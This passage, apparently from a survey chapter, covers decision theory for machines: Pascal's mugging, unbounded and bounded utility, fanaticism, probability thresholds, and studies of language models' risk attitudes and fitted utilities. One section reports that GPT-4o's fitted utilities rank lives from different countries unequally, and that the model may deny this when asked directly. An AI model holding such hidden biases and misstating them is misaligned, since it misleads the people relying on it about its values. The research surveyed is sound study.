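The procedure is more useful when a designer wants to apply several theories at once. Kolker and colleagues point out that systems that let theories vote have trouble comparing a utilitarian theory, which scores each action, with a moral rule, which only permits or forbids. Their program converts both into probabilities of defeat. The designer doesn't have to choose an exchange rate between utility and rule-breaking, because the program fixes one in advance. If the theories have equal rank, a 1% chance of breaking a rule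 counts as much as a 1% chance of an outcome the utilitarian theory condemns, whether that is a failed test or a death. Kolker and colleagues also warn that combining incompatible theories could produce the "worst of both worlds".

Both versions also assess a choice only from the end of each history, whereas Hansson would include earlier viewpoints too. If a machine makes someone unhappy and compensates them before the end, the assessment may leave out the temporary unhappiness. Kolker and colleagues raise this problem and leave it for future work.

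The procedure needs much more computation than expected utility does. An expected-utility planner can work backward from the time limit and keep one number for each combination of state and time. The 2025 planner judges a policy from each of its outcomes, so it needs the policy's separate histories, and their number can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If each of twenty steps can go two ways, a policy has about a million histories, and checking each outcome of one such policy against each outcome of another could take about a trillion comparisons.

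Kolker and colleagues reduce the computation by first discarding any policy that another matches or beats on every consideration. Each run of the insulin experiment took less than 60 milliseconds on a laptop. They still expect the computation to grow exponentially and recommend the current algorithm for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. For larger problems, they may try sampling histories at random. A sample would usually include the probable histories but could easily miss a rare one that is very hard to defend.

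## Pascal's mugger: tiny probabilities of enormous value

A history too rare to turn up in a random sample can still determine the result of an expected-utility calculation if it is good or bad enough. Anyone who can make a promise to the machine may be able to exploit this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, described the problem in 2007 and named it Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of eternity in heaven outweighs any finite reward.

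In *Pascal's mugging*, a dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him generously the next day. Pascal puts the chance of repayment at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times what the wallet contains. Pascal refuses because he thinks such a large repayment is much less likely than a small one. The mugger then claims to have magical powers. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has them and will keep any promise, however extravagant, at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶).

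Pascal values the contents of his wallet at one happy day, and his utility is the number of happy days he has. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would make the exchange exactly fair. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion, so paying has an expected utility of 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ − 1 = 99 days, and Pascal hands over his wallet.

Baumann (2009) points out that the mugger names the prize only after Pascal has committed himself to a probability. Pascal could insist on hearing the promise first, but this protects him from ever larger promises only if his probability falls at least in proportion to their size. If $p(N)$ is the probability he gives to a promise of $N$ days, he should pay whenever $N\,p(N)$ is above 1. Suppose a promise 100 times as large is 10 times less credible, so that $p(N)=10^{-16}/\sqrt N$. The expected gain is then $10^{-16}\sqrt N$, and Pascal should pay if the mugger promises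 more than 10³² days.

### Short programs for enormous numbers

Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) explains why a machine's probabilities might fall too slowly. He imagines a machine that approximates Solomonoff induction, a formal version of the idea that simpler explanations are more likely. The machine gives a hypothesis a prior probability of about $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A very short program can describe an enormous number. In Donald Knuth's arrow notation, 3↑3 is 3³ = 27, 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents made of that many threes.

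In Yudkowsky's version, the mugger threatens to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless he gets five dollars. Suppose his story takes 1,000 bits to describe when the number has one arrow, and ten more bits for each additional arrow.

| People threatened | Bits | Prior probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3↑3 = 27 | 1,000 | 9 × 10⁻³⁰² | 3 × 10⁻³⁰⁰ |
| 3↑↑3 ≈ 7.6 × 10¹² | 1,010 | 9 × 10⁻³⁰⁵ | 7 × 10⁻²⁹² |
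| 3↑↑↑3 | 1,020 | 9 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ | Practically 3↑↑↑3 |

Each arrow makes the story about a thousand times less probable, but the third one adds so many people that dividing by 10³⁰⁷ hardly matters.

In the comments on the post, one reader objected that paying might kill the people just as easily as refusing. If the two probabilities were exactly equal, they would cancel out. Another reader answered that people keep their word more often than chance. Even if that isn't true of wizards, the machine would have to find the two probabilities equal to hundreds of decimal places, and Yudkowsky worried that any tiny difference would override everything else in the calculation. A person would laugh and walk away, but a program has no such reaction unless someone writes it in. Yudkowsky admitted that he couldn't say what rule his own reaction followed.

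### When expected utility doesn't exist

The mathematician Peter de Blanc, who had discussed the problem with Yudkowsky in 2006, found that a machine of this kind has a problem even if no mugger approaches it. A simpler example of the difficulty is the St Petersburg gamble, which offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of utility, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite.

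De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers a machine that chooses an input $k$ and receives a number from an unknown environment. Its hypotheses include every computable function $f$ that fits what it has seen so far. The expected utility of the input is

$$EU(k)=\sum_f p(f)\,U(f(k))$$

where $p(f)$ is the probability of the hypothesis and $U$ is the utility of the number received. De Blanc assumes that $U$ is computable and has no upper or lower limit on its size, and that a program can calculate a positive minimum for each hypothesis's probability. He then proves that the sum doesn't converge:

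1. Number all possible programs, and let $B(j)$ be the largest output that any program up to number $j$ gives for input $k$. No computable function can stay above $B$ forever.
2. For each $j$, there is a hypothesis that fits all the data and makes the size of the utility at least $B(j)$.
3. The probability of that hypothesis is at least $1/q(j)$, where $q$ is a computable function.
4. Since $B(j)$ is at least $q(j)$ infinitely often, infinitely many terms of the sum have a size of at least 1.

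This sum has no finite value because its terms do not shrink toward zero, as convergence requires. Under these assumptions, a computable utility function gives every input a finite expected utility only if the function is bounded, meaning that every outcome's utility lies between a fixed minimum and maximum.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to the policies that theoretical agents such as Marcus Hutter's AIXI compare. If utility depends only on what the agent perceives and is unbounded in both directions, every policy's expected utility is undefined, so the agent has no way to rank its policies. De Blanc lists four possible changes: let utility depend on more than perceptions, use a utility function that no program can compute, consider fewer hypotheses, or bound the utilities. He thinks the last may be the simplest.

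A real program adds up a finite list of outcomes, so it always gets a total. But the total may depend on where its designer ended the list, because the next outcome could outweigh all the earlier ones.

### Ten times the prize for slightly less chance

A similar problem arises without a mugger or a theory of priors. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to trade it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of ten years. He then keeps offering trades that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After $n$ trades, the ticket gives a $0.999^n$ chance of $10^n$ years.

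| Trades | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.0045% |
| 23,000 | 10²³⁰⁰⁰ | About 1 in 10 billion |

Each trade looks like a bargain, and each multiplies the expected number of happy years by almost ten. Someone who accepts all of them has swapped a certain year of life for almost certain death that night. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory has to accept one of three things:

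- **Fanaticism:** a tiny enough probability of a great enough good is better than any certain good. (Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness.)
- **Timidity:** at some point, a slightly lower chance of winning is unacceptable no matter how much larger the prize is.
- **Non-transitivity:** one option can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

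A machine with a non-transitive ranking could take every trade, pay to get its original ticket back, and start again. Beckstead and Thomas mostly leave non-transitivity to others and concentrate on the first two options.

Timidity can't be defended by saying that the devil's prizes are already enormous. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Someone offers to change the prize to a 99% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 1% chance of saving 999. This looks much better. The next change raises the larger number to 100,000 and lowers the smaller one to 998. After a thousand such changes, the raffle gives a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory may have to say that this is no better than the original raffle, in which case it must reject at least one of the changes.

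### The case for accepting the gamble

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2022) argues that people should accept gambles that offer a tiny probability of enormous value. In his main example, $2,000 can either prevent one death from malaria or pay for research into positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance, perhaps 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. His definition of fanaticism doesn't require infinite value, since a large enough finite number of lives has the same effect on the calculation.

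Most people find this conclusion absurd. Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study he cites, jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk at all. These findings are a good reason to distrust the intuition, but they don't show that fanaticism is true.

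The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simple argument for taking such gambles, based on the ex ante Pareto principle that Harsanyi used. Suppose a machine can give one extra year of life to one person chosen at random from a million, or take a one-in-a-million chance of giving all of them 1.01 extra years each. Everyone has the same chance of benefiting either way and would get slightly more from the gamble, so everyone should prefer it. If it makes no moral difference who receives the certain year, the machine should take the gamble over the sure benefit, despite a 99.9999% chance of achieving nothing. The argument works for any number of people. However, those who reject ex ante Pareto when outcomes are uncertain can reject it here too, and the argument as it stands is compatible with some bounded theories, such as one that maximises average welfare.

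Wilkinson argues that if fanaticism is false, the best choice today can depend on how many good lives there were in remote times and places that nobody can affect, such as ancient Egypt. Beckstead and Thomas make the same point with a distant galaxy that may contain $n$ good lives, whatever we do. Option B would create $n$ good lives here with a tiny probability $q$, in a case where the other galaxy is empty. Option C would create a trillion times as many lives here, with a trillion times the probability, but only if the other galaxy contains the $n$ lives. C seems obviously better, yet a timid theory will sometimes deny that it is, because C gives a slightly lower chance than B that there are any of these lives in either galaxy.

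Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, replies that the general principles behind these arguments are inconsistent with fanaticism, although narrower versions can still support it. Fanaticism also has strange results. Given two independent St Petersburg gambles, a fanatical machine would swap any finite prize from the first for a ticket to the second, yet it can't rank the second gamble above the first. Beckstead and Thomas show that any fanatical theory faces a problem of this kind, even if it doesn't use expected utility. Under a risk-weighted rule like Buchak's, for instance, the mugger can still succeed by promising more.

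Fanaticism also leads to an obsession with infinite rewards. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants are almost certain that infinite value is impossible. These descendants can use their resources to build a utopia or to search for a way to create infinite value anyway. If they were fanatical, they would probably keep searching, and would stop only if they became completely certain that they would fail.

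### Putting a limit on utility

A bounded utility function stops the mugger, because no promise can be worth more than the bound. The economist Robert Aumann defended bounds with a similar case, which *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarises. If utility were unbounded, for any chance of survival, however small, some prize would make it worth risking a long and happy life. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* accepts this argument but notes that one could instead give the happy life infinite utility. That resembles putting the life in the highest class of a lexical ranking and has the same drawbacks.

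Suppose a machine assigns saving $n$ lives a utility of

$$u(n)=1-e^{-n/1{,}000{,}000}$$

This function has the same shape as the one Forethought recommends for an AI system's own money. Saving one life is worth about a millionth of a unit, and no number of lives is worth more than one unit. If the mugger asks for $5 and the chance that he keeps his word is 10⁻¹⁶, as Pascal assumes, no promise he makes is worth more than 10⁻¹⁶ units. At Wilkinson's price of $2,000 per life, $5 would save 0.0025 lives, worth 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ units, so the machine refuses. It would pay if its designer had chosen a scale of more than 25 trillion lives instead of one million.

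The lower scale has serious drawbacks. Once the machine has saved ten million lives, saving another million is worth only about 1/22,000 as much as saving the first million. The machine would prefer saving ten million people for certain to a 99.99% chance of saving any larger number, including everyone who will ever live.

The results are worse for harms. Suppose the machine scores deaths by the same function with a minus sign. It must choose between letting ten million people die and taking a gamble with a 99.99% chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth and a 0.01% chance of killing nobody. The certain deaths score −0.99995 and the gamble scores −0.9999, so the machine takes the gamble.

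A bounded utility function can even recommend long shots. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, historians in a utopia believe that the past was very good but can't quite rule out that someone falsified the records. A machine that counts past lives may choose an action that helps a few people if the records are false over one that helps everyone alive if the records are true. The records are far more likely to be true, but in that case total value is already so close to the bound that helping everyone alive adds almost nothing.

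Moral uncertainty can also stop a bounded value function from protecting the machine against the mugger. Suppose the machine gives 99% weight to the bounded function and 1% to a plain count of lives, scaled so that both assign the same value to the first life. If it maximises the weighted sum, the mugger needs to promise only about 2.5 quadrillion lives to get his $5. Beckstead and Thomas use Harsanyi's theorem to show that this happens whenever someone handles moral uncertainty by expected utility and gives any weight to a fanatical theory. A machine could avoid this by following only the theory it considers most probable, but it would then ignore even a 49% chance that its action was an atrocity.

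*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) studies how fitness changes over generations of AI programs that design their successors, where utility measures what a program's activity is worth. Even if almost all programs approach the same level of fitness, expected utility may not approach the value of a program at that level, because a small chance of one catastrophic program could push it toward minus infinity. The paper proves that this can't happen if fitness has an upper limit and the average utility at each level of fitness is bounded and varies continuously with fitness. Assuming bounded utility makes the mathematics manageable, but it doesn't show that the harm from a real catastrophe would be limited.

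### Ignoring small probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have revived the idea. Monton argues that without this rule, people who maximise expected utility can ruin themselves on gambles like the mugger's. Smith argues that practical decisions always have some tolerance, so nobody can be required to keep considering ever smaller probabilities. This suits a machine, which has to stop calculating at some point. Wilkinson points out that on the reading Smith prefers, if there are only finitely many outcomes, the threshold is lower than the probability of every one of them, so a machine following that version would still pay the mugger.

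A fixed probability threshold would stop the mugger, but the result depends on how the designer divides up the outcomes. Suppose a machine ignores any outcome less likely than 1 in a million. It counts a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash. But if its designer splits the crash into a thousand equally likely variants by speed and angle of impact, each has a probability of 1 in 10 million, and the machine ignores them all. The Munich planner predicts positions as a continuous distribution, in which every exact position has a probability of zero, so the threshold would exclude all of them.

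A threshold also makes a machine ignore small risks that it could avoid with no downside. If two rescue plans differ only in that one has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing the crew, the machine ranks them equally. Monton suggests breaking such ties in favor of a plan that does at least as well as the other whatever happens. But if the riskier plan is also one second faster, neither plan meets that condition, and the machine would risk the crew's lives to save one second.

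Beckstead and Thomas offer a better version, which they call tail discounting, though they don't endorse it. For each outcome, the machine calculates the probability of a result at least that bad, or at least that good, rather than the probability of that outcome alone. If the probability is below the threshold, the outcome matters only for breaking ties. The thousand variants of the crash now count, because together they have a probability of 1 in 10,000. But the threshold still creates a sharp jump. A chance of saving 10⁸⁰ lives that is just below the threshold is no better than a chance of saving one life that is just above it.

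The philosopher Petra Kosonen has shown that even this version is vulnerable to money pumps, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. A money pump is a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave the chooser worse off. A two-stage lottery shows how unstable such a machine's choices can be. Suppose a ticket has a 1 in 10 million chance of saving a billion lives, and a machine with a threshold of 1 in a million sells it for a dollar. One ticket in a thousand survives the first draw, and each survivor has a 1 in 10,000 chance in the second. If the ticket it sold survives, the machine would then value it at 100,000 lives, although it knew from the start how the draw would work.

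Thresholds also fail when small risks add up, as with the library's hundred recommendations. Suppose each trip in a self-driving car carries a 1 in a million risk of killing someone, and the car's software ignores risks that small. Over ten million trips, the software would ignore ten expected deaths. The designer could make these deaths count by applying the threshold to all the trips together. But someone would then have to decide which choices to group, and if the group included every choice the machine will ever make, there might be hardly any ordinary risks small enough to ignore.

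### Doubting large promises

Another remedy is to change the probabilities instead of the utilities. A machine could start with a prior that penalises a hypothesis in proportion to what is at stake, so that a story about a million times as many people is a million times less likely. If the machine has only finitely many actions, this also avoids de Blanc's result. His proof relies on computable positive lower bounds for the probabilities of a sequence of hypotheses, and the stakes in that sequence grow so fast that no program could calculate such bounds under this prior.

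The economist Robin Hanson discussed such priors in a 2007 comment on Yudkowsky's post, which the Wikipedia article *Pascal's mugging* cites. He suggested that it might be more promising to assume that the number of people hurt has little correlation with what a random person claims to be able to do. This fits the mugging better, since the mugger gives no reason to think $5 is connected to the fate of other universes. But the machine still has to judge that the correlation is weak enough.

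Smith and Winkler's correction for the optimizer's curse works in a similar way. Suppose true values vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a claim's typical error is as large as the claim itself. The correction then reduces a claim of 10 to about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001, so the larger claim counts for less. But this result depends on assuming that true values follow a normal distribution, which makes enormous values almost impossible from the start.

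A machine that penalises large promises this heavily may be unable to learn that one is true. If the prior probability is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, the mugger could raise it to about even by correctly predicting 333 coin tosses in a row. If it is 1 in 3↑↑↑3, he could predict tosses for the rest of the universe's history without noticeably raising it. Yudkowsky considered penalising hypotheses that need a lot of computation and found a similar problem. A machine with that penalty might conclude that distant galaxies are lights painted on a backdrop, because a backdrop takes less computation than real galaxies.

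### Muggers and ordinary disasters

None of this is a reason to ignore ordinary disasters that are unlikely but serious. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging*, the term applies only when the stakes are high and the probability is tiny, though people sometimes use it for any argument about high stakes. The entry compares the usual case for reducing the risk of human extinction to the case for voting, which few people consider a trick even though one person's chance of changing the result is small. Taking small risks seriously also doesn't mean always avoiding them. Francis, in *Summary*, an introduction to Beckstead and Thomas's paper, says it would be unreasonably timid to stay at home and run out of toilet paper because a car might kill you on the way to the shops.

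Suppose a machine monitors a dam that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year and would kill 5,000 people if it did. That is 0.5 expected deaths a year, and an inspection that halves the risk prevents 0.25. The failure probability can be estimated from records of similar dams and tests of the dam's parts. If the estimate is ten times too high, the inspection still prevents 0.025 expected deaths, which may or may not justify the cost. The mugger's claim can't be checked against records, and he can offset any reduction in its probability by adding another arrow to the number of lives at stake, written in up-arrow notation.

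The two cases also differ when repeated. A company that runs thousands of dams will have some failures, so the expected number of deaths roughly predicts the actual number. If a machine met a thousand of Bostrom's muggers every day for a century, and each had an independent 10⁻¹⁶ chance of keeping his promise, the chance that any of them would do so would be about 1 in 270 million. If the machine paid every time, it would almost certainly make 36.5 million payments and get nothing back.

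*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a 2021 paper by Balfour, presents cases that are harder to classify. It replaces the magical powers with plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic estimates of how everyday actions might affect it, but the probabilities are still minute. Ignoring small probabilities may not settle such cases. According to a summary of Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, she argues that concern for the far future can be justified even if people discount small probabilities. Many people may each have a negligible chance of preventing a catastrophe but a substantial chance together, as with the ten million car trips, and a machine that ignored each contribution would let the catastrophe happen.

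## Language models choosing among risky outcomes

Unlike JEREMY and the Munich planner, a large language model is not given a formula for weighing outcomes. Developers train it to predict text and then to give answers that people approve of, and neither step supplies a utility function. But the model will still choose between £5 for certain and an even chance of £12, and researchers can test whether many such choices are consistent with maximising expected utility.

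### Fitting utilities to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, collected 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked 23 models which of two states they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers, so that a habit of picking the first option would cancel out. In this method, a preference is a tendency to choose one state more often than the other.

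The researchers then look for utilities that would explain these tendencies. Each outcome $x$ gets an average utility $m_x$ and a variance $v_x$, and the chance that the model picks $x$ over $y$ should be

$$\Phi\big((m_x-m_y)/\sqrt{v_x+v_y}\,\big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives 50% when the two average utilities are equal and approaches 100% as the average utility of $x$ rises further above the other.

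Suppose a model picks a holiday over a bicycle 84% of the time and a bicycle over a parrot 69% of the time, and every utility has a variance of 0.5, so the square root of the sum of any two variances is 1. The holiday's utility is then 1 higher than the bicycle's, and the bicycle's is 0.5 higher than the parrot's. If the parrot's utility is set to 0, the bicycle's is 0.5 and the holiday's is 1.5, and the model should pick the holiday over the parrot about 93% of the time. If it usually picks the parrot instead, no set of utilities will fit its choices well.

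The fit improved with capability, which Mazeika and colleagues measured by scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam. The largest models also had fewer cycles, in which a model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Cycles occurred in less than 1% of the triples sampled from these models, whereas choosing at random would produce them in 25%. But outcomes as different as a parrot and a change in property law are probably easier to rank consistently than outcomes of similar value.

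### Lotteries

A model can rank outcomes consistently without weighing probabilities, so Mazeika and colleagues tested for this by adding lotteries to the options, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of $0. They estimated each lottery's utility from the model's choices, as they did for other outcomes, and compared it with the probability-weighted average of the prizes' utilities.

In the example above, a lottery with an even chance of the holiday or the parrot should have a utility of 0.75. With the same variances, the model should pick this lottery over the bicycle about 60% of the time. If the model picks it only 31% of the time, the lottery's fitted utility is 0 and the error is 0.75.

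More capable models had a smaller average error. The same was true when the lottery was an uncertain event with no stated probabilities, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election. The utility of that event was roughly the average of the utilities of individual candidates winning, weighted by their chances. For these events, the correlation between the error and the exam score was about −0.68.

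This agreement isn't automatic, because the utilities come from how consistently a model picks one outcome over another, not from how it gambles. But lotteries with even odds are a weak test, because a model that ignored probabilities and valued every lottery halfway between its prizes would pass. If the chance of the holiday were 10%, the correct utility would be 0.15, but that model would still give 0.75.

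Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open questions, such as which painting in a museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time, so the utilities predict open-ended answers fairly well but still miss many of them.

### Exchange rates between lives

The most widely alarming result concerns people. Mazeika and colleagues had models compare different numbers of lives from different countries and fitted a curve for each country:

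$$U(N)=a\ln N+b$$

where $N$ is the number of lives. From the curves they calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, traded about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked lives in the United States below lives in China, and those below lives in Pakistan. The researchers note that the same model may deny any such preference if someone asks it directly.

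An exchange rate like this doesn't determine what the model would do under uncertainty. If utility were proportional to lives and a Japanese life counted ten times as much as an American one, the model should prefer any chance above 10% of saving one Japanese person to saving one American for certain. But the fitted curve uses the logarithm of the number of lives, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so saving nobody has no finite utility and the curve can't give a break-even probability.

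Where the curve applies, it implies extreme caution. An even chance of saving 1 or 100 people has the same utility as saving 10 for certain, although the gamble saves 50.5 on average. The experiment compared fixed numbers of lives, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4o would be that cautious.

The rate may also depend on the number of lives compared. Suppose the slope $a$ for Japan is 0.8 times the slope for the United States, and one Japanese life is worth ten American lives. Then 100 Japanese lives are worth about 400 American lives, so the rate falls from ten to one to about four to one. A single rate is accurate for all quantities only if the slopes are equal.

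### Rankings that exist only on average

Pooling answers can create a ranking that the individual answers don't have. Suppose a model chooses among three options under two orders of presentation.

| | Picks X over Y | Picks Y over Z | Picks X over Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| Reversed order | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 60% |

The model's preferences form a cycle in each order. In the first, it prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, and in the reversed order all three preferences flip. The averages nevertheless give the ranking X, Y, Z.

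Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, gave five models pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was morally worse. The descriptions covered seven moral principles, including physical care, fairness, loyalty and respect for authority, which made 21 pairs. The researchers gave each model every pair at six levels of severity and in both orders, producing 60 sets of choices across the five models. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model's output, before any reasoning.

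In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's more probable answers fitted a single ranking. Deciding each pair by coin toss would produce such a fit in only about 1 set in 400. But the model followed the ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair in only 8 sets, 6 of them from GPT-5.2. The researchers also tested whether a model might be using several rankings at different times, and only 13 sets fitted that description.

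Swapping the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking, or the violations of one, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity. In one case, Grok 4.1 Fast ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and as the second least bad in the other.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had a clear ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok, that average ranking matched none of the model's individual sets.

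The study didn't retest the fitted utilities in Mazeika and colleagues' *Utility Engineering*, and its options were deliberately similar in severity, which makes consistent answers harder. But *Utility Engineering* also pools answers across the orders in which options are presented, so its exchange rates could have the same weakness. A designer who wants to rely on such rates should first check that each order gives about the same numbers.

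### Gambles for money, points and chips

Models are more consistent with small sums of money. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) had nine models choose between a sure amount and a 50:50 gamble, with sums from 20p to £12. Each model made 90 choices in each of 30 runs. The table shows how often each model gambled when the gamble's expected value was higher than, lower than or equal to the sure amount.

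| Model | Gamble better | Gamble worse | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 99.9% | 0.2% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 2.6% | 27.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 97.2% | 8.6% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.9% | 5.6% | 26.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.3% | 10.0% | 38.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5% | 10.8% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.9% | 53.6% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.0% | 21.2% | 22.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 31.9% | 22.8% | 10.8% |

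GPT-5.2 came close to maximizing expected value, while GPT-4o mini took more than half of the bad gambles. Eight of the nine models usually took the sure amount when the gamble had the same expected value, which suggests they are slightly cautious. The models weighed losses an estimated 0.88 to 1.59 times as heavily as equal gains, whereas most people weigh them about twice as heavily.

Even these choices can depend on context. Kimi K2.5 took only 73.9% of the good gambles and took 26.1% of the bad ones when the researchers included its earlier answers in each prompt.

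Asking a model for utilities and then calculating expected utility from them could give quite different results from letting it choose. Marks and Vollberg also asked the models how happy each win or loss would make them, without claiming that the models feel anything. For the two models they studied most closely, ratings rose roughly with the amount to the power of 0.2 when the models rated each outcome separately, and to a power close to 1 when they rated all the outcomes together. With a power of 0.2, winning £10 rates only 1.6 times as high as winning £1, so a program using those ratings would choose a certain £1 over an even chance of £10. With a power of 0.95, it would choose the gamble. A designer who wanted ratings to reflect the amounts would do better to have the model rate all the outcomes together.

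In *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave four older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) a series of 50:50 gambles for points. From GPT-4 onward, each version gambled more than the last, and the newest made the most consistent choices and had the least aversion to losses. However, a player who maximised expected points would gamble in 55% of these trials, so gambling more often is an improvement only up to that rate.

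In poker, models have to estimate the odds themselves. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), Rong, Huang and colleagues had six models play no-limit Texas Hold'em against copies of themselves, in 30 sessions of 100 hands. GPT-5.4 voluntarily entered about 45% of hands and raised before the shared cards were dealt in about 21%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro entered 18% to 23%. When all six models played at the same table, GPT-5.4 played more boldly and Gemini more cautiously, while the other four didn't change significantly.

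The researchers then raised the big blind, a compulsory bet that sets the cost of playing, from 10 chips to 200, while each player still started with 1,000. Most models entered fewer hands. GPT-5.4 mainly cut back on raising, and Gemini hardly changed. These differences look like stable attitudes to risk, but they could partly reflect skill, because a player who enters many hands may like risk or may have judged correctly that those hands are worth playing.

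### A 5% disaster

Caution about outcomes doesn't help if a model gets the probabilities wrong. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* that five models treated improbable events as less likely than they are and probable ones as more likely. They tested GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. Each model saw ten boxes, some red and some blue, guessed the color of the box that hid a coin, and bet between 5% and 95% of its points on the guess.

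The researchers described the distortion with a formula. If the two colors are equally attractive in themselves, a chance $p$ counts as

$$\frac{p^{\alpha}}{p^{\alpha}+(1-p)^{\alpha}}$$

where $\alpha=1$ means no distortion. The average estimates of $\alpha$ were between 4.3 and 5.0 for the models and 2.9 for the 120 people who did the same task.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an action has a 95% chance of a total benefit of 2 and a 5% chance of a disaster worth −60, while doing nothing gives 0. The last column shows how bad the disaster would have to be for the machine to refuse to act.

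| $\alpha$ | 5% counts as | Expected utility | Refuses if disaster is worse than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | −1.10 | −38 |
| 1.5 | 1.2% | 1.26 | −166 |
| 2.9 | 1 in 5,000 | 1.99 | About −10,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 2.5 million | 2.00 | About −5 million |

The machine should do nothing, since the break-even probability is about 3.2%. But it acts if $\alpha$ is above about 1.16, so a small distortion is enough to reverse the choice. JEREMY made the opposite error by treating every remote danger as a 20% chance.

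However, there are good reasons to doubt the estimates. The boxes offered chances from 10% to 90%, so the figures for 5% are extrapolated. More seriously, Li and colleagues used the same formula for the probability that a player picks each color. Someone who knows that the chance of red is exactly 60% should pick red every time, but under the formula such consistency counts as distortion. Two of the models' estimates were 4.98 and 4.99 with almost no variation, which suggests that the fitting procedure stopped at a maximum of 5. The estimates also imply that ordinary people treat a 5% chance as 1 in 5,000, which is hard to believe.

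The models changed their bets less than people did as the odds improved, and o4-mini and DeepSeek R1 bet about 90% of their points throughout. They may have treated a 60% chance as nearly certain, but betting as much as possible at any odds above even also maximises expected points. A clearer test would set a small, certain benefit against a rare, large loss and vary the probability of the loss.

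The wording of the task may matter too. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 19 variations of the task, and it consistently picked the more probable color in all except those that presented the task as an economic or medical decision.

### Drones and patients

In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) tried to separate how dangerous a model considers a situation from how cautiously it acts. Six models and 100 people steered a simulated drone in uncertain wind, decided how urgently a patient needed treatment, and allocated investments. In each task they first rated the risk and then chose a more cautious or more aggressive action. If two models rate the risk at 60% and one acts more cautiously, the difference can't come from how they rate the danger.

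Most models were consistent within a task. At similar risk ratings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its most common action 99.7% of the time on average. Grok 4 did so 80% of the time, and only 66% in the medical task.

Five of the six models also ranked in the same order from most cautious to most aggressive in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the most aggressive in the drone task but the most cautious with patients and investments. With Grok 4 included, the correlation between the drone ranking and each of the other two was 0.33, which is not statistically significant. The researchers found perfect agreement among the other five models by excluding Grok 4 after seeing the results.

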